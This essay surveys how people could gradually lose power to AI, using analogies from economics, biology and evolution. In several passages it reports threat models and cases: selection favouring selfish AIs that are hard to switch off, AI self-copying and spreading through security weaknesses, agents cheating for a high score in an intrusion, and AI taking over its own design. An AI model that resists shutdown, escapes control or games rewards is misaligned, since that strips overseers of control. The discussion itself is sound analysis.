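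A firm needs staff, who can quit or strike. It also needs customers, most of whom live on wages. If AI does the work, the firm no longer has to keep staff content, and it can sell to other firms and to people with property. A firm that keeps its human managers out of loyalty may lose business to one that replaces them, so even owners who dislike the change come under pressure to make it.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who wants troops to fire on a crowd needs soldiers willing to do it, but he wouldn't have to persuade robots. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, argues that governments funded by AI would lose their reason to look after people, as rentier states do when they live on oil income instead of their citizens' labour. The comparison is useful, but the paper overstates it by claiming that most citizens of such states, including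 Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. Norway also has a great deal of oil, but it was a working democracy before it found any. The source of a government's money may matter less if people already have firm control of the state when the money arrives.

Culture is the least obvious case. Customs that stop people from eating, working or raising children tend to die out along with the people who follow them, which has limited how harmful human cultures can become. If machines wrote most of the songs, news and political arguments, and provided much of people's companionship, an idea could spread widely even if it harmed everyone who believed it.

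These losses would make one another harder to repair. Workers who lose their jobs can ask the government for help, but the firms that replaced them have more money for lobbying. Voters can demand new laws, but they may form their opinions with help from AI systems those firms run. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes the result as an effectively irreversible drift in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests.

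*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people may first lose work to teams of people and AI assistants, before machines compete with them directly. If the people on those teams rely on AI so heavily that their output stops reflecting their own values, and the teams still win business, important work could drift away from what people care about even though people are still employed to do it.

People could still be well off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which they remain numerous and prosperous but have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. It counts the loss as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence, and it adds that depending on AI needn't lead to such a loss. People might enjoy that life as much as the one they have now, but they would have no recourse if whoever provided for them stopped.

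### Who would lose power

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson objects that people could lose their wages without losing their wealth. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If they do earn wages, their pay may fall to what it costs to run them, because anyone can make more copies. Governments could also tax AI incomes at more than 50% and give the money to people. People with money would still decide which films and songs succeed, even if machines made them all.

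Davidson agrees that most people could lose power, but thinks they would lose it to other people. Only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If their AI systems gave honest advice, they would foresee losing control themselves and find it fairly easy to agree on how to prevent it. He guesses that everyone losing power to well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims. These are rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper, so his estimate should be given little weight.

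One reply is that people can own something without controlling it. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't set the rates or decide how to spend the money. Owners who leave every decision to AI because it decides better than they do might end up in his position. The British crown is an awkward example, though, because its loss of power looks more like an open struggle than a gradual drift that kings failed to notice. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II.

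A better reply is that ownership protects people only while a state enforces it. Today, someone who loses her savings can go back to work. If her work were worth almost nothing, a single confiscation or bad investment could ruin her permanently. It may also be hard to know what to own. A fund that holds today's largest companies could miss the ones that matter after a rapid change in technology, and those companies may not sell shares to the public. Beren Millidge states the conclusion in the title of a 2025 essay, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*.

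Davidson's objection corrects the claim that everyone would lose, but it offers little comfort to people who own nothing. They may not care much whether the power they have lost belongs to machines or to the thousand people who own the machines. There is some difference, though, because those owners would probably want human beings to go on existing, if only for their own grandchildren's sake.

Davidson also asks whether handing decisions to AI would be so bad. He says that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that a trustworthy AI might serve them better than they serve themselves. He adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, but that time helps only if people still have the means to respond when the problem becomes obvious.

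Jedlička complains that societies in these scenarios slide into catastrophe without real opposition. The scenarios include feedback that worsens the decline but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest or a change in public attitudes. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people can decline to walk through. He also expects people to react before the technology arrives, much as depositors can bring down a healthy bank because they believe it will fail. Such reactions can do harm as well as good, and Jedlička claims only that they make the future less predictable than a steady decline.

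He is right that people would resist. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this power. Opposition would have the best chance while firms and armies still needed people, or if it had already produced laws that would hold after that.

### Machines as our descendants

Parents look after babies who do no work for them, so something other than need can sustain a relationship. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as the children of our minds, who would inherit our culture instead of our genes. He was content for them to take our place.

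Machines would keep people for this reason only if they saw us as parents and cared what happened to parents. It is easy to imagine them seeing us as parents, since today's language models learn from human writing. But descent alone doesn't produce affection. Mammals rarely feed the parents that fed them. Adults who support their parents usually do so because of a shared childhood and the customs of their society, and a machine might have neither.

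Moravec didn't expect the bond to last. He thought people would benefit from the machines' work for a time, then fade away as the machines left to seek their own fortunes. He was giving people a reason to accept their replacement, not explaining why machines would keep them. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, rejected even that consolation in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) because he doubted that robots would be our children in any sense.

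### Lovelock's cool planet

The English scientist James Lovelock thought that machines would have a selfish reason to preserve life. He was known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things help keep the Earth fit for life. The sun has grown brighter over billions of years, and in his view plants and algae have helped offset this by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. In *Novacene* (2019) he argued that electronic beings would also suffer if the planet overheated, so they would want to keep the living things that cool it.

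Lovelock argues that machines would need the biosphere to keep the Earth cool, even if they no longer needed human labour. His argument holds only if life regulates the climate as he believed, the machines stay on Earth, and they have no easier way to cool it, such as shades in orbit. The oceanographer Toby Tyrrell concluded in *On Gaia* (2013) that the evidence doesn't support the first of these conditions.

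Even if Lovelock was right about all of this, a machine that followed his reasoning might protect forests and plankton, which cool the planet, and prefer that there were fewer people, because we have been warming it.

### Hinton's machines that care

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, expects any capable AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control. In August 2025 he proposed giving such systems "maternal instincts". His reason, quoted in Rogelberg (2025), *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, is that the only example we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby."

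This bond would not depend on people being useful, just as a mother's care doesn't depend on her baby being useful. But someone would first have to find out how to build it. According to zhangxinyue (2025), Hinton admitted that the technical details were unclear and urged researchers to start work on them. The machine would then have to keep caring about people even though it could change itself. Hinton thinks "most" such machines would, because a mother who cares about her child doesn't want to stop caring. That leaves open what the others might do.

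*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tries to state what the machine would need. Suppose an AI gives a person's safety a value of 1,000 and its own project a value of 10. It will protect the person for now, but it will sacrifice her if the project's value rises to 1,001. The paper therefore treats care as a boundary the machine must never find worth crossing, however valuable its other goals become. This requirement is clear, but stating it doesn't explain how to train a machine to meet it. Training can produce behavior its designers didn't intend, as it did when OpenAI's agents learned to cheat in 2026.

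The philosopher Paul Thagard argues that human care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. TechCentral.ie, which reports his view, adds that a machine could at best simulate caring, and that a simulation doesn't guarantee how the machine will behave when its incentives change. The point about incentives is stronger, because a machine that reliably protected people would be enough for Hinton's purpose whether or not it felt anything, but nobody knows how to show that the behaviour would last. TechCentral.ie also objects that maternal instinct is partly a myth, since mothers differ so much. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li was not persuaded by Hinton's proposal either.

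The psychologist Alison Gopnik had already suggested that AI researchers learn from caregivers, including grandparents, babysitters and preschool teachers. Many of these people care for children they did not give birth to. If care can grow out of a role and a history with a particular child, it may depend less on hormones than Thagard supposes, though all of Gopnik's examples are human.

Hinton's comparison also exaggerates how much a baby controls. A baby can wake his mother at night, but he doesn't decide where the family lives. He will also grow up, and a good mother prepares him to manage without her, whereas people in the care of a superior AI might stay dependent forever. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that people who can leave everything to machines will lose their abilities. The writer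 Brian Christian sees this as a possible result of bad caregiving, in which AI spoils us. The paper also points out that care is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their business too. An AI could care deeply about one family and treat everyone else as a threat to it.

*Eigenism* (2026) proposes bonding AIs to people through shared history. An AI that spent years with one person would accumulate memories and projects that exist nowhere else, until her flourishing became part of its own interest. The paper contrasts this with control, since a caged mind "has no reason to care about its jailers once the cage breaks." For the bond to protect her, the AI would have to value her continued life and not just its record of her, which it could keep after she died. The bond would also do nothing for people without such a companion, and the company running the AI could end the relationship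 by deleting the AI.

### Property, taxes and rights

Many pensioners live well without doing any work that others need. They live on savings and on rights that younger people respect, usually without asking what they get in return. The law could give everyone a similar position if the people who control the machines keep obeying it even when they could get away with breaking it.

Society could afford to support people whose work is no longer needed. In the earlier example, workers earned $100 out of an output of $10,000. A tax of about 1 per cent on the other $9,900 would double their income. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) calls for giving displaced workers a "small sliver" of the growing output. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. Whether the owners would agree is a political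 matter. *Position* argues that governments should introduce the tax while they still have a reason to want it.

Some legal scholars would also give AI systems a place in the law. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes companies that AI would run and people would own. It acknowledges the objection that this would speed up gradual human disempowerment, but argues that AI will become a larger part of the economy anyway. It adds that human owners would limit what the AI could do, since they would be reluctant to let it use the company's assets for its own aims.

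Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that AI systems with rights to own property and make contracts would gain more from peaceful trade than from conflict. This relies on Ricardo's argument about trade, and the letter-writer's case shows the same problem with it. If an hour of her work saves only 50 cents' worth of machine time, an AI loses very little by ending the trade, and it might gain much more by taking her land.

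Property rights might still survive if machines and their owners needed them to deal with one another. Seizing people's property could make every other owner nervous. But legal systems have often protected some owners while dispossessing others. European settlers in North America enforced one another's titles to land they had taken from the people already living on it.

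## Why partnerships between species last or break down

Most land plants trade with fungi that live in their roots. The plant supplies carbohydrates and the fungus supplies nutrients from the soil, with no legal system to enforce the exchange. Kiers and van der Heijden (2006), in *Mutualistic Stability in the Arbuscular Mycorrhizal Symbiosis*, give the partnership's age as 450 million years. If something similar could hold people and machines together, their partnership would not depend on affection or on anyone's respect for the law.

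Why such partnerships last is a puzzle, because natural selection should lead each partner to give as little as it can. A fungus that took the plant's carbohydrates and supplied fewer nutrients in return would save energy, and could leave more offspring than its neighbours. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* compares this problem to a tragedy of the commons, in which short-term gains for each user ruin a shared resource, but adds that mutualisms are still abundant.

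### What makes cheating unprofitable

Partner choice partly explains why partnerships between species last or break down. Organisms keep or reward partners that cooperate and drop those that do not. *Coevolution and the Effects of Climate Change on Interacting Species* gives the example of *Medicago truncatula*, a small relative of alfalfa, which sends more carbohydrates to the fungi that help it most. The fungi form partnerships only with the roots that provide the most carbohydrates, so either partner receives less if it gives less.

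Sanctions punish a partner that is already in place. In 2003 the biologist Toby Kiers and her colleagues reported an experiment on soybeans, which house nitrogen-supplying bacteria in their roots. The researchers surrounded some of the roots with air that contained no nitrogen, so the bacteria there could not supply any. Those bacteria reproduced less, apparently because the plant cut their oxygen. The researchers had caused the shortfall, so the plant must respond to how much nitrogen it receives, whatever the reason.

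Sanctions may be uncommon, though. *The Hole Truth*, a study of bumblebees that take nectar through holes in flowers, notes that there are few convincing examples of effective sanctions, even though individuals that fail to reciprocate are everywhere in nature.

Shared transmission keeps partners cooperating without punishment. Aphids inherit Buchnera bacteria from their mothers, so bacteria that weaken their host are less likely to be passed on. In *The first major transition*, Koonin (2026) proposes that something similar happened at the origin of life. In his model, the first genetic elements were selfish elements carried by simple cells, and they became useful partners once their copying was tied to the cell's division.

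Sometimes helping a partner also benefits the helper. *Current Perspectives in the Study of Mutualism* describes ants on the Kenyan savanna that live in a tree's hollow thorns and feed from glands on its leaves. When an elephant starts to feed on the tree, the ants climb inside the elephant's trunk and sting. By defending the tree, the ants protect their own home and food supply. They would gain much less from defending it if they moved to a new tree every week.

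### How partnerships end

In 2006 the biologists Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms described three ways a mutualism can break down. One partner can turn into a parasite, abandon the other, or die out. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) adds that a species may switch to a new partner.

When partners begin to harm each other, both can die out. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* describes a simulation in which, under some conditions, the plant and the fungus each evolved to take a resource that only its partner needed. This helped in the short run, because a weakened partner could take less in return, but the damage escalated until both populations went extinct.

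Partnerships can also fail without cheating. Corals that lose the algae they depend on can starve, and *Facultative mutualisms* cites coral bleaching as a case where losing an obligate partner causes a whole ecosystem to collapse. Another species can also break up a partnership. According to *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, invading ants have disrupted the partnership between African acacias and their resident ants.

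The root fungi provide the best evidence about abandonment. *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* compares plant species and finds about 25 independent cases in which plants gave up the fungi completely. These plants had switched to other helpful microbes or evolved another way to get nutrients, such as digesting insects. Even partners that need each other can sometimes become independent. In *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium*, researchers put stress on bacteria that had to exchange amino acids to grow, and the partnership broke down. The study suggests that autonomy may be the best response to stress when each partner holds back the other's adaptation.

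The ecologist Megan Frederickson argued in 2017 that theorists had exaggerated the danger of breakdown. She pointed out that experimenters can easily change how much partners exchange, but the family trees of species show few mutualists that became parasites. *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms* likewise says that cheats and cooperators can coexist over long evolutionary periods. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as cheating. *Cheaters must prosper*, a review by Jones, Afkhami and colleagues, including both Sachs and Frederickson, argues that the usual definitions don't reliably identify behaviour that threatens a mutualism. For example, a bee that robs a flower may do the plant no measurable harm.

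Frederickson's evidence is incomplete because a family tree of living species misses partnerships that ended with both partners extinct. But it does suggest that partnerships break down more often because one partner has a good alternative than because one starts to harm its host.

### A condition for cooperating

A simple calculation illustrates why alternatives matter so much. Suppose that in each round of a partnership a partner gains *b* and gives up *c*, and that after each round the partnership continues with probability *w*. A partner that cheats gains *b* once without giving up *c*. The other partner then leaves, and the cheat gains *v* per round alone.

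Cheating saves *c* now. It loses *b* − *c* − *v* in every later round that the partnership would have lasted. The expected number of those rounds is *w* + *w*² + *w*³ + …, which equals *w* ÷ (1 − *w*). Cooperation therefore pays if

(*b* − *c* − *v*) × *w* ÷ (1 − *w*) ≥ *c*,

which simplifies to *w*(*b* − *v*) ≥ *c*. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, the results are:

| Earnings alone (*v*) | Loss in each later round | Lowest *w* at which cooperation pays |
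|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

A partner that would earn nothing alone should cooperate even if the partnership has only a one in five chance of lasting another round. A partner that could earn 4 alone should cooperate only if the partnership is certain never to end, and one that could earn more than 4 should never cooperate. Cooperation can therefore end because a partner would do better alone than before, even if the partnership produces as much as it did and nobody has become more hostile.

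The calculation also assumes that the other partner always notices cheating. Suppose *v* is 3 and *w* is 0.9, so the partnership would last another nine rounds on average. A partner that is caught cheating loses 9 to save 1. If it is caught only one time in twenty, its expected loss is 0.45, which is less than the 1 it saves.

A third species can also affect whether a partnership lasts. *Parasites may help stabilize cooperative relationships* reports that a parasite of fungus-growing ants could make cooperation the better choice even in a single encounter, where cheating would otherwise win. In simulations, partners that always cooperated outcompeted partners that always cheated once 51 per cent of them were infected.

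### People as the choosing partner

People already exercise partner choice with AI. Customers can cancel a subscription, developers can retrain or shelve a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and regulators can forbid a use. Money, chips and electricity then go to other systems, much as *Medicago truncatula* sends its carbohydrates to better fungi. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people's responses affect how AI reproduces and AI's behaviour affects human population growth.

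This works only while people can refuse a system or replace it. A hospital whose staff have forgotten how to run a night shift without its AI can complain about the service, but the supplier knows it won't leave. Keeping several suppliers would help. Batstone, Carscadden and colleagues note in *Using niche breadth theory to explain generalization in mutualisms* that most mutualists associate with several partners that offer the same type of reward, although theory predicts that they should associate only with high-quality ones. But two AI products may be built on the same model. Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set during training, so *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* treats their failures as correlated. If a hospital buys two such products, both may fail on the same night.

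The condition for cooperating also shows how the balance could shift against it. Machines can't yet maintain themselves, so their *v* is close to zero. As closure rose, *v* would rise and the value of human help, which is part of *b*, would fall. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks reaches the same conclusion with a different argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He observes that people rarely cooperate with ravens, and writes that reciprocity makes sense only as long as people can benefit AIs.

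Meanwhile, people's own *v* may fall if they lose the skills they would need to manage alone. They would then have good reason to keep cooperating, even on worse and worse terms.

### Are smartphones parasites?

Rachael Brown and Rob Brooks, who compare smartphones to parasites, argue that people often can't drop a phone that exploits them. According to ANU, Brown says evolution shows that to correct such a relationship, a host must be able to detect the exploitation and respond to it. Phones make both difficult, because much of the exploitation is hidden and users have come to rely on the device. In ANU Reporter's *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, Brown says the lack of friction that makes phones so useful can also be exploited.

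In *The six-legged smart phone*, Brown and Brooks conclude that users can't reliably restore a mutualism through individual choice, because companies know far more about users than users know about companies. They favour collective action, such as Australia's ban on social media for children, restrictions on addictive features, and limits on the collection and sale of personal data.

Biologists have a strict test for cheating. In MSUToday's *It's not cheating unless a species gets hurt*, Maren Friesen, one of Jones's co-authors, says the behaviour must raise the cheat's fitness above the average for its own population and lower its partner's fitness below the average for the partner's population. The first condition is plausible for phones if fitness means the number of copies, since an app that holds attention longer earns more from advertising and can pay for more growth. The second would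 require heavy phone users to have fewer surviving children than other people because of their phones. Brown and Brooks's complaint is about lost time, attention and privacy, which a count of children would hardly measure.

Well-being is a fairer measure of whether a phone is a parasite. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of American Facebook users to stay off the site for four weeks. On average, the users who stayed off reported slightly higher well-being than the comparison group, and they still used Facebook less after the payments stopped. This supports a modest version of the charge against Facebook, but it is little evidence about the map or the camera on the same phone, so "parasite" may fit particular apps better than the whole device.

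Another experiment supports the case for collective action. Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues asked American students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram. Most wanted payment to leave while their friends stayed, but on average they would have paid to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included. Leaving alone is hard for them mainly because others stay. A user's decision to stay therefore doesn't show that the relationship is good for her, and a regulator may be able to coordinate a change that she can't make alone.

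### Hendrycks and the breeders

Hendrycks argues that natural selection can act on AI because it doesn't require biology. It requires variation, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and differences in how fast variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, since companies build many different ones, base new models on old ones, and copy what sells. In his view, companies' control over what goes into the next model, which they also have with phones, therefore won't protect people from AI.

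Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish AIs. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and rivals will imitate it. An AI that is difficult to switch off will likewise outlast one that is easy to switch off. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, which requires no bad intent. He even counts an AI that takes over someone's job without knowing what a human is, a definition so broad that it could also include a power loom.

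In *The Selfish Machine* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that what selection favours depends on who does the selecting. They compare AI with domesticated animals. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, so they meet Hendrycks's conditions. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral once it escapes that control. By this standard AI is still domesticated, since companies decide which models to copy, release or retire.

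Boudry and Friederich don't equate "domesticated" with "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could do the same with AI. Breeders can also produce traits they didn't want. New potato varieties have sometimes been poisonous because growers chose plants by their visible traits without understanding the genes.

Hendrycks had anticipated the objection about breeding. He says that competitive pressure effectively determines which AI a company selects, because the company selects the one that keeps it in business. Boudry and Friederich answer with aviation, which became much safer although airlines compete fiercely. They credit regulation and passengers who avoid unsafe airlines. This is a good answer for failures that are hard to hide, such as plane crashes, but an AI that misleads its owner may look like an excellent product.

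Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested what happens when a market doesn't put a price on everything that matters. They created populations of 20 AI agents that did arithmetic with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on the same model and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, mistakes were free, but each token of output (roughly a short word or part of one) cost 1. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, which got an altered copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors.

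An agent with average results at the start would have gone bankrupt in its fifth round in either market. After 25 rounds, the populations looked very different:

| Market | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Charges for mistakes | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

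Accuracy fell in the second market, though nobody there had asked for wrong answers. Agents that wrote less survived, and a model that writes out fewer steps makes more mistakes. The agents couldn't have planned this, because they had no memory and nobody told them the payment rules or whether their answers were right. The third market shows that random rewriting of the instructions did not cause the collapse, since accuracy rose there, though the rise could have been chance.

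Pilgrim and colleagues chose a task in which they already knew that accuracy and length go together, so the experiment shows that such a side effect can happen, but not how often. It supports both sides of the argument about breeding. People set the rules of the market, and each population moved in the direction those rules rewarded, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. But people also bred inaccuracy, which they would have hated, because they rewarded cheapness and didn't check the sums. Real customers would soon notice that nine answers in ten were wrong, but they might take much longer to notice that an AI was flattering them.

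### Could AI go feral?

Boudry and Friederich agree with the other camp that selfish AI systems could win if such systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computers. They disagree with others about how near this is. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who work on evolution and AI, distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection happens in the open without human control. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry welcomes the distinction but thinks the ecosystem scenario is further off than they suggest.

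Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding can fail too, because testers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or spread to other computers by exploiting security weaknesses. These results make escape more plausible. For the copies to evolve, they would also have to differ, pass on their differences and keep finding machines to run on. Müller and colleagues accept that the copying is not yet a product of evolution, but argue that the stakes are too high to wait.

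Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing whether the whole system around a model, and not just the model, has become able to evolve.

### Partners that people design

The comparison with other species fails in an important way. Animals and plants tend to behave in ways that spread their genes, because ancestors that didn't left fewer descendants. People design AI systems and train them towards goals that need not have anything to do with how widely a system spreads. A model could become the most copied program in the world without aiming to be copied. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents pursued a high score, and as a result the company quarantined the main model behind the intrusion.

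The condition for cooperating predicts what an AI will do only if the AI's goals resemble the payoffs in the calculation. A model that doesn't care whether it keeps running has no reason of its own to fear replacement. The threat of replacement still influences its developer, who would lose the income, and replacement still removes the model. But people couldn't count on an AI to behave well just because its survival depended on them, and they shouldn't assume that it would turn on them as soon as it could manage alone.

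A plant can reward a fungus only for what it supplies now, but developers could in principle build into AI the lasting care for people that Hinton proposed.

AI systems can also take over their own design. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) points out that when AI systems generate and select their own improvements, they partly decide the direction of their own evolution. Boudry and Friederich anticipated this, and argue that such a system would have no reason to submit to blind selection. That makes a struggle among feral machines less likely, but the system would be choosing by its own criteria, so people could lose their role as breeders even if no copy ever escaped.

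## Whether people and AI could become one evolving unit

A few evolutionary biologists have asked whether people and AI could merge, so that natural selection acted on the two together. Neither would then multiply without the other. This would be a closer union than those between breeders and their animals or soybeans and their bacteria, which remain separate organisms. The ancestors of our own cells merged in a similar way with the bacteria that became mitochondria.

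### How two microbes became one cell

The cells of animals, plants and fungi keep most of their DNA in a nucleus and burn their fuel in smaller bodies called mitochondria. These cells descend from a partnership between a bacterium and an archaeon, a microbe from a separate branch of life. Each could once live and reproduce by itself. After the bacterium came to live inside the archaeon, the two began to reproduce together, because each time the cell divided, both daughter cells received some of the bacteria. Those bacteria evolved into mitochondria, which have lost most of their genes and can't survive outside a cell.

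In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major transitions in evolution. One feature of such transitions, according to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, is that things that could replicate independently can afterwards replicate only as parts of a larger unit. Genes joined into chromosomes this way, and single cells into bodies. The last transition on the list was the change from primate to human societies through language. Critics object that it doesn't fit, because people did not become parts of a higher-level individual.

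A larger unit is an evolutionary individual if it varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole. The biologist Rainey (2023) explains in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that a honeybee colony qualifies. Colonies differ from one another and produce new colonies, which resemble the old ones because a single queen's line connects them. Human societies also differ, and one can expand and replace another, but they don't produce daughter societies. Rainey compares this replacement to grey squirrels replacing red squirrels in Britain.

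The hardest condition for two unlike partners to meet is passing on their traits together. If each new cell had lost its bacteria and picked up others from the surrounding water, a good pairing would have lasted only one generation. Selection could not have favoured it, however well the partners worked together.

### Reproduction with outside help

It is hard to see how a group could start to reproduce, because reproduction seems too complicated to arise without natural selection, and groups can't evolve by natural selection until they reproduce. Rainey proposes that a group's surroundings can do the reproducing for it at first, which he calls ecological scaffolding.

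He imagines a pond in which microbes form a mat around each reed. When a mat eventually grows too heavy and sinks, cells from a surviving mat drift to the empty reed and start a new mat that resembles the one they came from. The cells cannot build a body, but the gaps between the reeds keep the mats separate and the drifting cells give them offspring, so natural selection can begin to favour some mats over others.

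Rainey also describes an experiment on two strains of a bacterium that differ only in whether they glow green or red. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell put equal mixtures of the two strains into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the wells, took two samples of about 100 cells from each, and used these to start 60 new wells. When they chose wells at random, the green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds, because it grows faster. When they instead chose the wells closest to yellow, the color of an even mixture, yellow communities survived.

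Selection among communities had therefore overcome selection among cells, even though the cells had no bond with each other and the communities relied on the researchers to reproduce them. Rainey expects that with more time, mutations that kept the mixture steady would spread, and the communities could then manage without the researchers. Mathematical models support this, but the experiment did not get that far.

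Laws and customs could do among people what the reeds do in the pond. Rainey says a government could in principle assign people to groups, forbid them to have children outside the group, and split the most successful groups in two. He thinks such groups would never hold together without constant force, because individuals would gain by breaking the rules. He considers a merger between people and AI much more likely.

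### Three routes to a merger

In September 2025, Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg presented the idea to a wider audience in the journal PNAS. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, then described three ways it might happen. "Autogenic" means arising from within. People made AI, whereas the archaeon and the bacterium began as separate organisms. Rainey points out that this would make a transition easy to miss, because the new part would look like a tool. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that he is working out how anyone could recognise a transition, not predicting one.

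| Route | How the AI continues | Do person and AI reproduce as a unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | Developers keep updating it, and it has no offspring | No |
| AI lineages | It makes copies that vary and compete | Only if the copies become reliably tied to people |
| Inherited AI | Parents pass their version to their children | Yes, if the child's AI takes after the parents' |

Today's large language models broadly fit the description of persistent AI. Developers retrain them on what they have learned from users, so improvements carry over to the next version. Rainey compares this to the French naturalist Lamarck's theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Such systems may affect human evolution. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) says that AI already influences whom people choose as partners and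 what careers and education they can get. But this influence would not be enough to make people and AI one evolving unit, since dairying also influenced human evolution without making herders and their cows a single individual.

Rainey discusses a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. People's reproductive success would then depend completely on the AI, but no human–AI pair would produce similar pairs, and he places this case mostly outside the definition.

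The 2025 paper is open to the same objection. Its opening, reproduced in Bownds's blog post *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), describes a hypothetical AI that is spread across the globe and functions as a unit but doesn't replicate. In Rainey and Hochberg's scenario, people would supply energy and reproduction, and the AI would act as the centre for information. This would be an extremely close partnership, but if there were only one such system, it would have no rivals or offspring, so selection could not act on it. By Bownds's account, Rainey and Hochberg also suggest that competition between cultures could become competition between hybrids of a culture and its AI. This would supply the variation, but the hybrids would still need some way to reproduce.

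### AI lineages and the missing tie to people

AI systems that copied themselves with variations would be evolving in their own right, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear could happen. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which announced their work, says such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics by taking genes from unrelated bacteria. An AI might likewise work out what it needs to survive, then find code that provides it.

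Borrowing code would make AI evolve faster but make a merger with people less likely. Similarly, bacteria that swap genes widely are less tied to the fate of one host. For selection to act on people and AI together, particular AI lineages would have to stay with particular people for generations. Rainey expects the interests of people and AI to diverge at times, so these partnerships would also need something like the sanctions that plants impose on their bacteria.

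Szathmáry warns that uncontrolled evolution could bring a new "major transition" in which AI replaces or dominates people. He uses the term more loosely than Rainey does. If AI replaced people, one species would have driven out another, as with the squirrels, and no larger individual would have formed. Müller and his co-authors want people to keep absolute control over AI reproduction. They appeal to the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That is a reasonable argument for restricting self-copying AI, but it is not evidence on whether people and AI could become one unit.

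### An AI handed down in the family

Rainey regards inherited AI as the clearest candidate for making people and AI one evolving unit. In his 2023 proposal, the law would require everyone to have an AI device, and parents would have to copy the contents of their own to a device for each child. This would not require adding anything to human DNA. Families would differ in their AI as well as their genes, and a combination that led to more surviving children would become more common. Parents already do a little of this when they give a child an old phone with their apps and subscriptions on it.

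Rainey suggests that the rule would work best if the AI came from only one parent, as mitochondria usually do. If a child inherited mitochondria from both parents, the different mitochondria could compete and harm the child. He also worries that a state or a religious group could tamper with what parents hand down and so influence a family's behaviour for generations.

One objection is that parents also hand down hammers. Rainey accepts that people and hammers have evolved together in some sense, since a hammer can affect its owner's survival and people improve the design. But he replies that AI learns from its user and responds immediately, so the two could come to depend on each other much faster.

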